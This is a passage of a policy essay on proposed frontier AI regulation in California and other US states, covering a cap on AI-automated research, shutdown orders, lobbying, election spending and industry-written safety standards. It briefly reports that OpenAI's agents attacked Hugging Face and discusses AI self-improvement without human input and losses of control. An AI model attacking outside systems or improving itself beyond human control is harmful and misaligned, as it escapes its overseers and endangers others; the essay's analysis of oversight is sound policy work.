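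**How companies could relabel the work.** Much of what agents do is hard to classify. An agent that repairs the software for handling training data could be doing AI research or routine engineering. Generating synthetic data is also ambiguous, because the data can improve the next model or a current product. A company might also have an employee approve each step and then describe the work as human research. An affiliate could buy access to the model like any other customer, so that its research was counted as customer use.

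Safety research is the hardest category. Every frontier company relies on AI for safety work such as monitoring agents and studying how models work internally, according to Hyperdimensional. A cap that included this work could therefore make models less safe. If the law exempted it, companies would be tempted to label doubtful projects as safety research, because understanding a model better often helps to make it more capable too.

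Drafters can reduce these problems but probably not remove them. They could define research by the activity rather than by the department that does it, count affiliates together (as SB 53 already does for revenue), and let evaluators inspect a random sample of jobs. The burden of proof would also help, because a company would have to justify a doubtful label.

**Does the cap fit the danger?** The governor's release warns of self-improvement "without human input". *Iron Makes Iron* calls this "strong recursion" and supports laws to keep people in control of it. It uses "weak recursion" for cases where a technology is one input into making more of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to produce iron. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. *Iron Makes Iron* accepts this as good evidence of weak recursion but finds almost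 no evidence of strong recursion.

The essay does not discuss California's cap, but its distinction between weak and strong recursion applies there. A limit on the share of computing power would restrict weak recursion, which is already routine, to prevent strong recursion, which may not have begun. The best defence of the cap is that the state could not safely wait, because no one knows how sharply weak recursion turns into strong recursion. The share of research done by AI is at least a visible warning sign. This reasoning supports having the power ready more than using it now, and the report also presents the cap as a power to have ready.

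**The percentage is a political decision.** Gan (2026) modelled a related choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In his model, a laboratory divides its computing power among research that makes models more capable, safety research, and customers. A regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe, but must not take too much service away from customers or delay any new capability past a deadline.

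A regulator can take extra computing power for safety research from customers without delaying new capabilities. Taking it from capability research delays them and gives safety researchers more time. The better source depends on how much customers would gain once the frontier work was finished. If they would gain a great deal, the regulator should avoid delay and take the computing power from current customers. If they would gain less, it makes sense to cut capability research as well.

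Gan then varied the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduced that chance from 75 to 51 percent in one case and from 25 to 14 percent in the other. Both results were within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also cut capability research.

On these assumptions, limiting research adds almost nothing to a rule that makes companies do more safety work. This is a useful challenge to the cap but doesn't refute it, because Gan's model limits all capability research, not specifically the part done by AI. More importantly, anyone using the model has to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, how much harm a year's delay would do, and how much today's services are worth to their users. The first is a factual question that nobody can currently answer. The other two depend partly on whose losses count, so a patient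 waiting for a new drug and a person who fears losing control of AI could accept Gan's equations and still want different caps.

A cap of 10 percent or 30 percent would therefore be a political choice even if experts proposed it. Legislators could write the number into the statute, which would make them accountable for it, but it would be hard to persuade them to update it. They could instead leave the number to an agency, which could act faster but has no electoral mandate to decide how much risk is "unacceptable". As a middle course, the statute would state what the cap must protect against and what officials must weigh, and the agency would set the figure and publish its reasons.

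In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments first to specify when automated research is likely to pose severe risks, and to encourage companies to move resources into safer work only past that threshold. They are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the downsides, and they warn against creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. This order would suit California, because the quarterly reports could begin at once and provide evidence for setting the threshold.

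Other proposals don't use a percentage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested on 30 November that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A waiting period is easier to measure than a share of computing power, but the law would still have to define "develop". A ban would need a workable definition of the forbidden system before anyone had built one.

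### Scope, speed, feasibility and legal risk

The report's co-authors defend limiting it to catastrophic risk by arguing that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to test models for other harms later. This is partly convincing, since licences, access rules and conflict-of-interest protections would carry over, but the tests would not. Evaluators can study in a laboratory whether a model helps people build weapons, while discrimination often appears only when an employer or a landlord uses the model on real applicants. An evaluator who is an expert on weapons may also know little about discrimination.

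The short schedule and the lack of public comment are another weakness. But California legislators had already debated much of what the report proposed, including compulsory audits, shutdown plans, and reports of losses of control in which nobody was hurt, in either SB 1047 or the July 2025 version of SB 53. They had not debated a compute cap, so the lack of public comment matters most there. Wiblin worries instead that ordinary lawmaking is too slow. He thinks AI could be doing essentially all the work of developing its successors by summer 2027, before a law passed in the ordinary way would take effect. Others find that forecast much too confident.

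Several parts of the plan may also be hard to carry out. There are not yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every laboratory in depth, and the state would have to hire people who could understand the evaluators' findings. A legislature could phase the audits in, starting with the largest developers, but checks would then be weaker during the period Wiblin considers most dangerous. A shutdown order also cannot recall copies of a model whose weights the developer has already published, so a new bill would need to limit such orders to models the developer still controls, as SB 1047 did.

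If companies sue, Wiblin expects them to argue that the reporting duties violate free speech, that California is regulating beyond its borders, and that the shutdown power denies them due process. Past rulings suggest that some of these arguments are stronger than others. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderated content. Figures on computing power are more factual and less contentious than those reports, but written risk assessments may be more vulnerable to a free speech challenge.

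On the second argument, the US Supreme Court in 2023 upheld a California law on pork sales even though it mainly affected farmers in other states. But a rule on research done outside California would be harder to defend than a rule on a product sold in the state.

The Supreme Court also accepted in 1981 that federal officials could halt dangerous surface mining immediately if a prompt hearing followed. The proposed shutdown order has the same structure, and its provisions on court review and the least restrictive measure should help it survive a legal challenge. The order is weakest on evidence, because an official who stops an AI model may have to persuade a judge with test results that experts interpret differently, while a mine inspector can usually point to a visible hazard.

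## Whether technical framing reduces organised opposition

Governments that give a contested rule to experts often hope for less opposition. The precise claim is that fewer groups will mobilise against a rule if experts present it as technical. The claim concerns only the number of groups, not how hard the remaining ones will fight or how much they will win. Only nine organisations registered against SB 53 or asked for changes to it, yet the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

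### Why it might work

The most obvious way technical framing could reduce organised opposition is by drawing less public attention. A dispute over computing thresholds is hard to follow, so journalists write little about it and campaign groups gain little by joining in. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, agree that an issue is less likely to become a public fight the more technical it gets. But they argue that people can make almost any issue prominent if they try.

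German banks wanted looser EU capital requirements, the rules on how much of a bank's funding must come from its owners. They persuaded other businesses and trade unions that strict requirements would reduce lending to small firms, and their public campaign succeeded. Li similarly warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would hurt universities and open-source programmers, although its duties fell on developers of very expensive models.

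Technical language may also keep groups from noticing that a rule affects them. A start-up that builds on another company's model may not realise that a threshold of 10^26 calculations could change which models it can buy. Frontier developers will notice, because they pay people to read such bills. Technical language therefore keeps out less attentive groups rather than the main opponents, and some of those groups would have supported the rule.

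An expert report can also make a rule harder to oppose. Once a panel has published its evidence, a warning that the rule will drive companies out of the state looks weak without supporting data. But a large company can pay for research much more easily than a parents' group can, so the need for data may discourage the strongest opponents least.

### Culpepper's argument

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper thinks low public attention favours business. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In all four countries the managers of large firms got the rules they preferred, often against substantial political opposition. They succeeded more through skilled lobbying and the deference of legislators and reporters to their expertise than through campaign donations.

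Culpepper calls this "quiet politics". It works on issues of low salience, which matter little to the average voter compared with other issues. Once voters care, politicians have a reason to learn the details and to side against business. Swiss companies experienced this after the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001 and the public learned how much the managers of failing firms had earned. Morgan and Ibsen recount that 67.9 percent of voters backed an initiative against excessive executive pay in 2013, although business opposed it.

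Informal working groups are a tool of quiet politics, because their members set the terms of a debate before anyone else joins it. A review of Culpepper's book, *Quiet politics* (2011), describes the Peters Committee, which the Netherlands asked in 1997 for a voluntary code on how companies should be run. A former chief executive chaired it. Listed companies, pension funds and the Amsterdam stock exchange had seats, but unions did not. Dutch companies largely ignored the committee's 40 recommendations. Scholars treat it as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that it suited the managers, whose priority was to keep their takeover defences.

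*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) argues that leaving issues to expert committees creates a bias towards business, since firms appoint or employ many of the experts. Nobody is likely to challenge this bias while the public isn't paying attention.

Culpepper's theory and the framing claim both predict little visible conflict over technical rules. If the framing claim is right, demanding rules should pass with little opposition because they are framed as technical, whereas Culpepper's theory implies that there is little to oppose because companies have already softened the rules. Counting opponents cannot show which explanation is correct, so one also has to check which requirements remain in the rule.

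His theory may not fit every expert body. Simstich (2025) points out in *Policy Design Below the Political Radar* that low public attention also strengthens officials who have their own expertise, which they can use to resist business. This is less reassuring for frontier AI, because few governments have such officials in that field.

The theory also works best when business is united. Culpepper accepts that companies now often act separately, which lets governments play them off against each other. Frontier AI developers are divided, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while OpenAI criticised it.

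### Five cases

The table compares five attempts to regulate frontier AI in three American states. "Light" duties mostly require companies to publish their plans and report incidents. "Strong" duties include compulsory outside checks and a power or capability to shut models down.

| Case | Expert commission first? | Strength of duties | Support and opposition | Lobbying and campaign money | Outcome |
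|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | No | Strong | Several of the largest developers and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it; Bengio defended it | No total for this bill | Passed both houses; vetoed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Yes | Light | 56 names registered in support, including Anthropic; nine business groups opposed it or sought changes | No total for this bill; $3 million later went to a group backing its author for Congress | Signed September 2025 |
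| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Apparently no comparable one | Light, after legislators dropped outside evaluation | Fierce opposition to outside evaluation | No total for this bill; two funds later spent $23 million on its author's race for Congress | Signed December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Apparently no comparable one | Medium, with compulsory outside evaluation | Unclear | Unclear | Became law |
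| California plan, 2026 | Yes | Strong | Becerra and AI safety groups support it; Anthropic welcomed it; no prominent campaign against it by early December | No total for this plan | Not yet law |

The lack of lobbying totals for each bill is a serious gap. California requires companies to report which bills they lobby on and their overall lobbying spending, but not how much they spend on each bill. A company could therefore spend far more on one bill than on another without the public records showing it.

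### SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 53 seems to be the best evidence that technical framing reduces opposition, but it also required less of companies than SB 1047 did. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which no commission had prepared, then signed SB 53, which was based on an expert report. SB 53 dropped the audits, the shutdown duty and the penalties for harm, so companies had less reason to oppose it however it was framed. SB 1047 was also a technical bill, built on the same compute threshold.

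Political conditions had also changed, though not entirely in the bill's favour. By 2025 most leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so a law requiring them would add little to those companies' burden. But Congress had just considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the White House treated SB 53 as another reason for one, according to *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025).

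The legislature passed both bills, but Governor Newsom, who commissioned the report, decided differently on each. If the commission helped, it may have been by changing his mind rather than by discouraging opponents from organising.

The letters on SB 53 show more clearly what the experts changed. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wrote jointly that they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. They asked legislators to follow the working group's findings more closely. The group's report had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size because small companies such as DeepSeek can build powerful models, and the associations cited this passage to attack the bill's revenue threshold. They also cited the report's advice on handling security flaws to argue that the bill required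 too much disclosure.

The report led opponents to argue from evidence, as the claim predicts, but it also gave them some of that evidence. The argument about small developers was sound but odd coming from business groups, because a legislator who accepted it would have had to regulate more companies. The associations also made objections in their letter that needed no research, calling a $1 million fine for a "paperwork error" excessive and asking that companies get at least 60 days to correct a violation.

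OpenAI avoided technical language and warned legislators that they might be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, California's 1970 environmental review law, began as a simple-looking requirement and led to years of lawsuits over new buildings. Californians, who were living through a housing shortage, could understand the comparison without knowing anything about compute thresholds.

All nine opponents on the committee's list are business or trade associations. Neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer is listed. The number of registered opponents therefore understates the opposition, because a company can object by letter or let its association object for it.

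The list of supporters is longer, although one sponsor, Encode, appears under three names. It is also more varied, including unions, iron workers, parents' organisations and the University of California. Outside groups still got involved despite the technical report, and most of them supported the bill. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener says opposition shows that a law is "actually doing something".

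The closest Californian parallel to Culpepper's argument is that the report says almost nothing of substance about liability, although SB 1047 would have made developers liable for certain disasters. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, complain that the report's release, more than halfway through the legislative year, probably delayed any liability law until at least 2026. They add that legislators might take the governor's endorsement of the report as a warning that he would veto such a law again.

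If Stein and Harris are right, one of the subjects that companies disliked most left the agenda without a public dispute. No public evidence shows that companies asked the co-leads to leave it out. Stein and Harris also compare the working group to the delaying tactics of tobacco companies, but that comparison goes too far because SB 53 followed so soon.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois both passed frontier AI laws, apparently without a commission like California's. Illinois had a task force on generative AI, but it covered subjects such as schools and jobs rather than the safety of frontier models. That these bills passed, as SB 53 did, suggests that a commission isn't necessary to overcome opposition.

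New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025. It requires a safety framework and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in SB 53. An early version also required outside evaluation, which met fierce opposition, according to CSIS. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December only requires developers to disclose whether they use outside evaluators.

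California dropped the same kind of duty in the same year and reached the same compromise, even though its legislators, unlike New York's, had a report by well-known experts recommending outside evaluation. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison among the five cases, and it suggests that expert backing did little to protect the most contested duty. The comparison is imperfect because Hochul signed her law three months after Newsom signed his and could have copied California's solution.

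Illinois's SB 315 is harder to reconcile with the framing claim. Illinois had no comparable commission, yet it made outside evaluation compulsory, a duty that California's commission had recommended and California's legislature had removed. CSIS concludes that the most demanding proposals in American states have failed and more modest ones have become law. SB 315 fits that pattern because it has no shutdown duty, but it suggests that the limit of what can pass may have moved.

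Timing could explain why Illinois approved SB 315 without an expert commission. The approval came after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's reported ability to find thousands of software flaws. Even the Trump administration briefly considered making developers submit such models for review before release. SB 315 shows that a commission was not necessary, but it is unclear who lobbied on the bill, and therefore whether Illinois faced less opposition.

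### The loud proposal of 2026

In an analysis covering events up to June 2026, CSIS found that the kill switch had "lost traction". None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained one. Three months later, Newsom asked experts how to require one.

No new technical argument seems to have caused the change. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* reports that politicians in both parties were then scrambling for proposals. State Senator Chris Cabaldon, chair of the committee that oversees technology, told the newspaper that California regulates barbers and sandwich shops more than AI companies.

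Newsom's commission was technical, but he often used non-technical language. "Kill switch" suggests a weapon or a runaway machine, whereas SB 1047 had used the drier phrase "full shutdown". In 2024, opponents such as Li used "kill switch" to make that bill sound frightening. By 2026 the rule's own sponsor was using the term, presumably because voters had come to fear the models more than the rule.

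In September, neither candidate to succeed Newsom, the Democrat Xavier Becerra or the Republican Steve Hilton, would commit to his plan, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). After Becerra had won and the report was out, he said that trust had to come from verification, "not pinky promises", and promised to put the report's standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority into law.

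The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects Becerra's statement and other praise. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said he had expected the kill switch section to be silly but found it useful. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, endorsed the combination of state standards and independent checks. It also wanted companies that invest heavily in AI research to count as large developers regardless of revenue. The governor's office chose the comments, so they show who supports the plan but not how widespread that support is.

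Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report, particularly on independent evaluation, which is friendly but commits the company to little. By early December no trade association seems to have begun a prominent public campaign against the plan. Legislators had no published bill to attack or defend yet, and companies may have preferred to talk privately to Newsom's staff during drafting. It was also a bad time for AI companies to be seen resisting safety rules.

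If companies can weaken the plan without much publicity, it will probably be in the parts that are hard to explain to voters. Voters can understand a kill switch, but few will follow an argument over who selects and pays the evaluators. Bullock noted that the report leaves those decisions to the legislature. The cap on automated AI research is also hard to explain, and Wiblin points out that Becerra did not mention it when he welcomed the report.

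### Money in the 2026 elections

While California's experts worked on the plan, the industry was openly spending on elections, mainly through Leading the Future. This is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money but cannot give it directly to candidates. Its backers include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They want light national rules in place of state laws.

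The network planned to run advertisements about subjects such as immigration and the economy instead of AI, a strategy borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). This fits Culpepper's theory rather well, because the donors evidently expected to do better if voters were not thinking about AI, even in a campaign that cost tens of millions of dollars.

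Public First, which supports stricter rules, was the main fund on the other side. It has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic is a frontier developer and would itself be regulated, so sceptics can reasonably ask whether it expects to benefit from rules that its competitors would find harder to meet.

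NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the clearest results. Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments and spent at least $54 million. It backed 48 candidates for Congress. Of these, 41 won, and two other races were undecided when the article appeared. Public First spent more than $63 million and won 10 of 17 races. Its winners included Manny Rutinel, who had helped write Colorado's AI law, and Wiener.

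The success rates of 85 and 59 percent are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future gave much of its support to candidates in safe seats. It lost some of the less certain races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, which she lost. Candidates who won did not always support the network's position either. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's new governor, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

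The race most relevant to the five cases was the June Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan, which Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Other legislators may have taken his defeat as a warning, but the money alone does not explain it, since Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future.

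The attack on Bores was also expensive for the industry's side. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected, and another major donor, Ron Conway, distanced himself from the network in October. According to an Intercept analysis reported in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

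Smaller groups and individual companies also took part. Meta announced $20 million for a fund in California and $45 million for state races elsewhere. The Guardrails Alliance, which opposes candidates backed by the AI industry, spent more than $1 million against each of two congressional candidates, and both lost.

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports another exit poll, in which 56 percent considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Much of the concern was about data centres and electricity bills, and earlier polls had suggested that few voters ranked AI among their main concerns. The results are good evidence that AI had become a prominent issue, but weaker evidence that voters cared about frontier safety rules in particular.

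Most of this money went into races for Congress, so it does not measure opposition to any one state bill. But it shows that AI regulation was still politically contested despite the work of experts and their technical reports. NDTV Profit notes that access to even a few members of Congress can help block or dilute a law, which is easier than passing one.

### What would settle the question

None of the five cases shows that technical framing kept groups from mobilising. The cases better fit a simpler explanation, that companies accept duties that match what they already do and fight those that would let outsiders check or stop their work. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both became law after losing compulsory outside evaluation, though only one had an expert commission behind it.

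The evidence slightly favours Culpepper's theory. California's legislators cut back SB 53 when AI was getting less public attention, largely at the request of business groups, while the governor proposed much stronger rules after AI had become front-page news. Similarly, The Loop's *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting* reports that citizen groups in the EU gain an advantage when they attract media attention, and that business loses influence when its lobbying becomes public. But the governor's 2026 plan has not yet passed, and Culpepper's theory does not explain why one leading developer paid for a campaign to regulate its own industry.

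A better test would hold the duties and the timing constant. Legislators in several states could introduce the same clause on compulsory audits in the same session, some with a technical report from an expert commission and others with an openly political case for it. Researchers would compare how many groups registered against each bill, what they spent, and how much of the clause survived. Ideally they would assign the framing at random, but no legislature is likely to allow that. They could more easily send two descriptions of the same clause to the policy staff of companies and campaign groups and ask whether they would oppose it, although answering a survey takes much less effort than lobbying.

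If the bills with technical reports attracted fewer opponents, the framing claim would be right if those bills also kept their audits, and Culpepper would be right if they lost them.

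## Writing rules that change who can compete

Companies judge a safety rule by its cost to their competitors as well as to themselves, so a company may support a rule that burdens it if the rule burdens its rivals more. Experts who choose a threshold or a testing procedure for safety reasons therefore also affect who can afford to build frontier models.

### Fixed costs and revenue thresholds

Much of the cost of complying with a safety law is fixed. A developer needs similar lawyers, security staff and outside tests whether its model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose these cost $5 million a year. That is 1 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but about 0.007 percent for one earning $70 billion. The larger company would probably have more models to test and more incidents to report, but even if it spent ten times as much, it would spend only 0.07 percent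 of its revenue.

Fixed penalties have the same effect. SB 53's maximum penalty is about 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just above the threshold and about 0.0014 percent for the $70 billion company.

A revenue threshold like SB 53's spares smaller companies most of these costs, but costs jump once a company crosses it. In this example, a company with $499 million in revenue pays nothing, and one with slightly over $500 million pays the full $5 million. If the larger company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $25 million in revenue to recover the cost, and until then it is worse off than if it had stayed below the threshold.

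The jump in duties at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold hardly matters to a fast-growing start-up, because a company whose revenue doubles every year would grow from $500 million to $525 million in less than a month. It matters more to a slow-growing company, or to one considering a merger, since SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates. Legislators could soften the jump by phasing in the most expensive duties over a company's first year or two above the threshold.

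The choice of measure also determines which rivals are exempt. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover developers that have used at least 10^26 calculations on a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A well-funded start-up with no product yet would escape most of SB 53's duties but not ARI's. Spending seems the better guide to whether a company can afford to comply, although the 2025 co-leads warned that it is hard to compare between developers.

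Small companies' exemption may not last. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that legislators may then need to act again.

### Open models and automated research

Some duties are harder for a company to meet because of how it distributes its models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, fix a flaw or withdraw the model. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't do any of this for copies that other people hold. A duty to monitor or withdraw models after release is therefore easy for closed developers to meet but may be impossible for open ones. Drafters who want to keep open models legal could instead require more testing before publication, including tests of copies that evaluators have retrained to remove the safeguards.

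The companies in this dispute have commercial interests in its outcome. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions that the Trump administration was considering on open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed only after their absence drew attention, and Anthropic, which has released no open weights, still had not signed when Mike Masnick wrote about the letter for Techdirt. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Masnick accused it of wanting to prohibit everything that makes such models useful. Anthropic competes with open models and Nvidia sells chips to the companies that build and run them, but the safety problem exists regardless of who profits.

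The compute cap that California's panel proposed could narrow or widen the leaders' advantage, depending on how legislators write it. A percentage cap could hurt challengers more, even though the leaders have the AI systems best able to do research. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and uses 25 for automated research, while a challenger with 20 units uses 10 in order to catch up. A cap of 20 percent would reduce the leader to 20 units and the challenger to 4, leaving the leader with 5 times as much as the challenger, up from 2.5 times. An absolute limit of 10 units would cut the leader's automated research by more than half and leave the challenger's unchanged.

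### The accusation of capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A few companies can each gain a great deal from a rule, while each customer loses too little to organise against it. He thought one of the main favours industries wanted from the state was control over the entry of new rivals.

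Bruce Yandle added in 1983 that such rules often have two kinds of supporter, whom he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists had moral reasons for wanting shops to stop selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers wanted the same law because they sold alcohol illegally while the shops were shut. Politicians could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists.

In frontier AI, the Baptists would be the researchers and campaigners who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be the leading laboratories. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes this accusation from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC): "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly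 and said their request for an exemption was a pretext for a cartel.

The laboratories' proposals usually exempt start-ups, but this only partly answers the charge that the rules would limit competition. The threat to the leaders comes from well-funded rivals one step behind them, not from start-ups with a few million dollars in revenue, and these rivals are about to cross the threshold where the exemption ends.

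A better reply is that much of the industry has fought rules that might have protected it from competition. Several of the largest developers opposed SB 1047, and, according to the California Assembly, various technology trade associations opposed SB 813, the Californian bill on independent verification organisations. Companies expecting to profit from expensive safety rules should have welcomed both bills. One leading company could still gain from rules that hurt the industry as a whole, so this opposition does not rule out self-interest in the case of Anthropic, which has supported more regulation than most.

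Yandle's theory also doesn't show that the Baptists are wrong. It is more useful for examining individual clauses than for guessing motives. A tested shutdown plan would reduce risk even if only one company made frontier models. A clause that let existing developers decide who may accredit auditors would mostly give them power over competitors, so drafters should be much more suspicious of it.

### What researchers have found

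*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) is the best-known study of capture in this field, though it predates the current state laws. Kevin Wei and three co-authors asked 17 experts on American AI policy what would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how.

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. This is almost the opposite of Sacks's complaint. Agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of the information that reaches officials in nine. The industry's prestige and its influence on the media each came up in seven.

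These numbers reflect which channels of influence experts noticed or suspected, not how much any channel changed a law. Seventeen people are also too few to represent the field.

Later evidence is mostly journalism. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, says that the White House drafted an executive order on a joint public-private AI regulator. The plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. If the anonymous sources are right, this is the outcome Wei's experts feared, though large companies were divided over the regulator, with three in favor and two against.

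The better numbers on how compliance costs affect competition come from privacy law. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites when the EU began enforcing its data protection regulation in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained share.

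The overall change had faded by the end of that year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. A rule can evidently favour large companies even if they did not write it. It is uncertain how far this applies to frontier AI, because that market has far fewer companies and much higher entry costs.

### When companies write the standards

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test frontier models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokers fund and the government oversees. According to TechCentral, AI laboratories would pay for the new body, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. Laboratories would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to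 work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States.

Companies had reason to want a published test, which would be easier to plan for than a sudden order. In June the US government had put two Anthropic models under export controls days after their launch, and Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide for about two weeks. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed Hassabis's plan within a day. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

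Hassabis's proposal would cover open and closed models from any country and exempt start-ups and academic systems. But he expects testing to become a "prestige kind of asset". If banks and hospitals start to demand the testing body's approval, start-ups will have to get tested anyway or lose those customers, so the exemption may help them less than it seems.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that a voluntary result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". He also warns that a process limited to companies can let governments appear to be acting.

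By September the plan had lost its government backing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

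李 writes that SAFA would write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and set the benchmarks used to determine which models need assessment. The working group had not decided who could join SAFA or whether it would test models itself. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models, who may have little part in writing its standards.

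According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), SAFA's planners also took FINRA as their model. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve FINRA's rules, and federal law forbids those rules to burden competition more than the law's purposes justify. SAFA would lack an important protection because it would have no equivalent of the Commission to review its rules.

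The White House accord of September 2026 leaves even more to each company. The Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, lists four commitments: robust internal controls, an internal team to run them, an external auditor chosen by the company, and a board committee to oversee the work. The institute likes this flexibility and thinks the FTC might punish companies that break a public promise. But it notes that smaller companies had no say in the accord, even though courts could come to use it as the standard for judging them too.

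| Scheme | Who sets the standards | Who chooses the evaluator | Who is covered | The government's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body | A board with an independent majority | The body tests models itself | Frontier developers, except start-ups and academics | Backing at first, then possibly a legal requirement |
| SAFA, as reported | SAFA | Undecided, though SAFA would accredit auditors | Undecided; Meta and many open developers probably not in the first round | None |
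| White House accord | Each company designs its own controls | Each company | Signatories | Possible FTC action over broken promises |
| California's 2026 plan | The state | The state licenses evaluators and may assign them | Large developers or all AI companies (accounts differ) | Licensing, court action and shutdown orders |

A dispute over electrical wiring shows how a private safety standard can shut out a rival. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires, in its model electrical code. Makers of steel conduit, who said plastic was unsafe in a fire, recruited people to join the association and vote against it, and plastic lost by four votes. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel companies could still be liable under antitrust law, even though they had followed the association's voting rules. Competitors' seats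 and votes on a body like SAFA therefore matter as much as the quality of its tests.

### Why competitors may not simply agree to slow down

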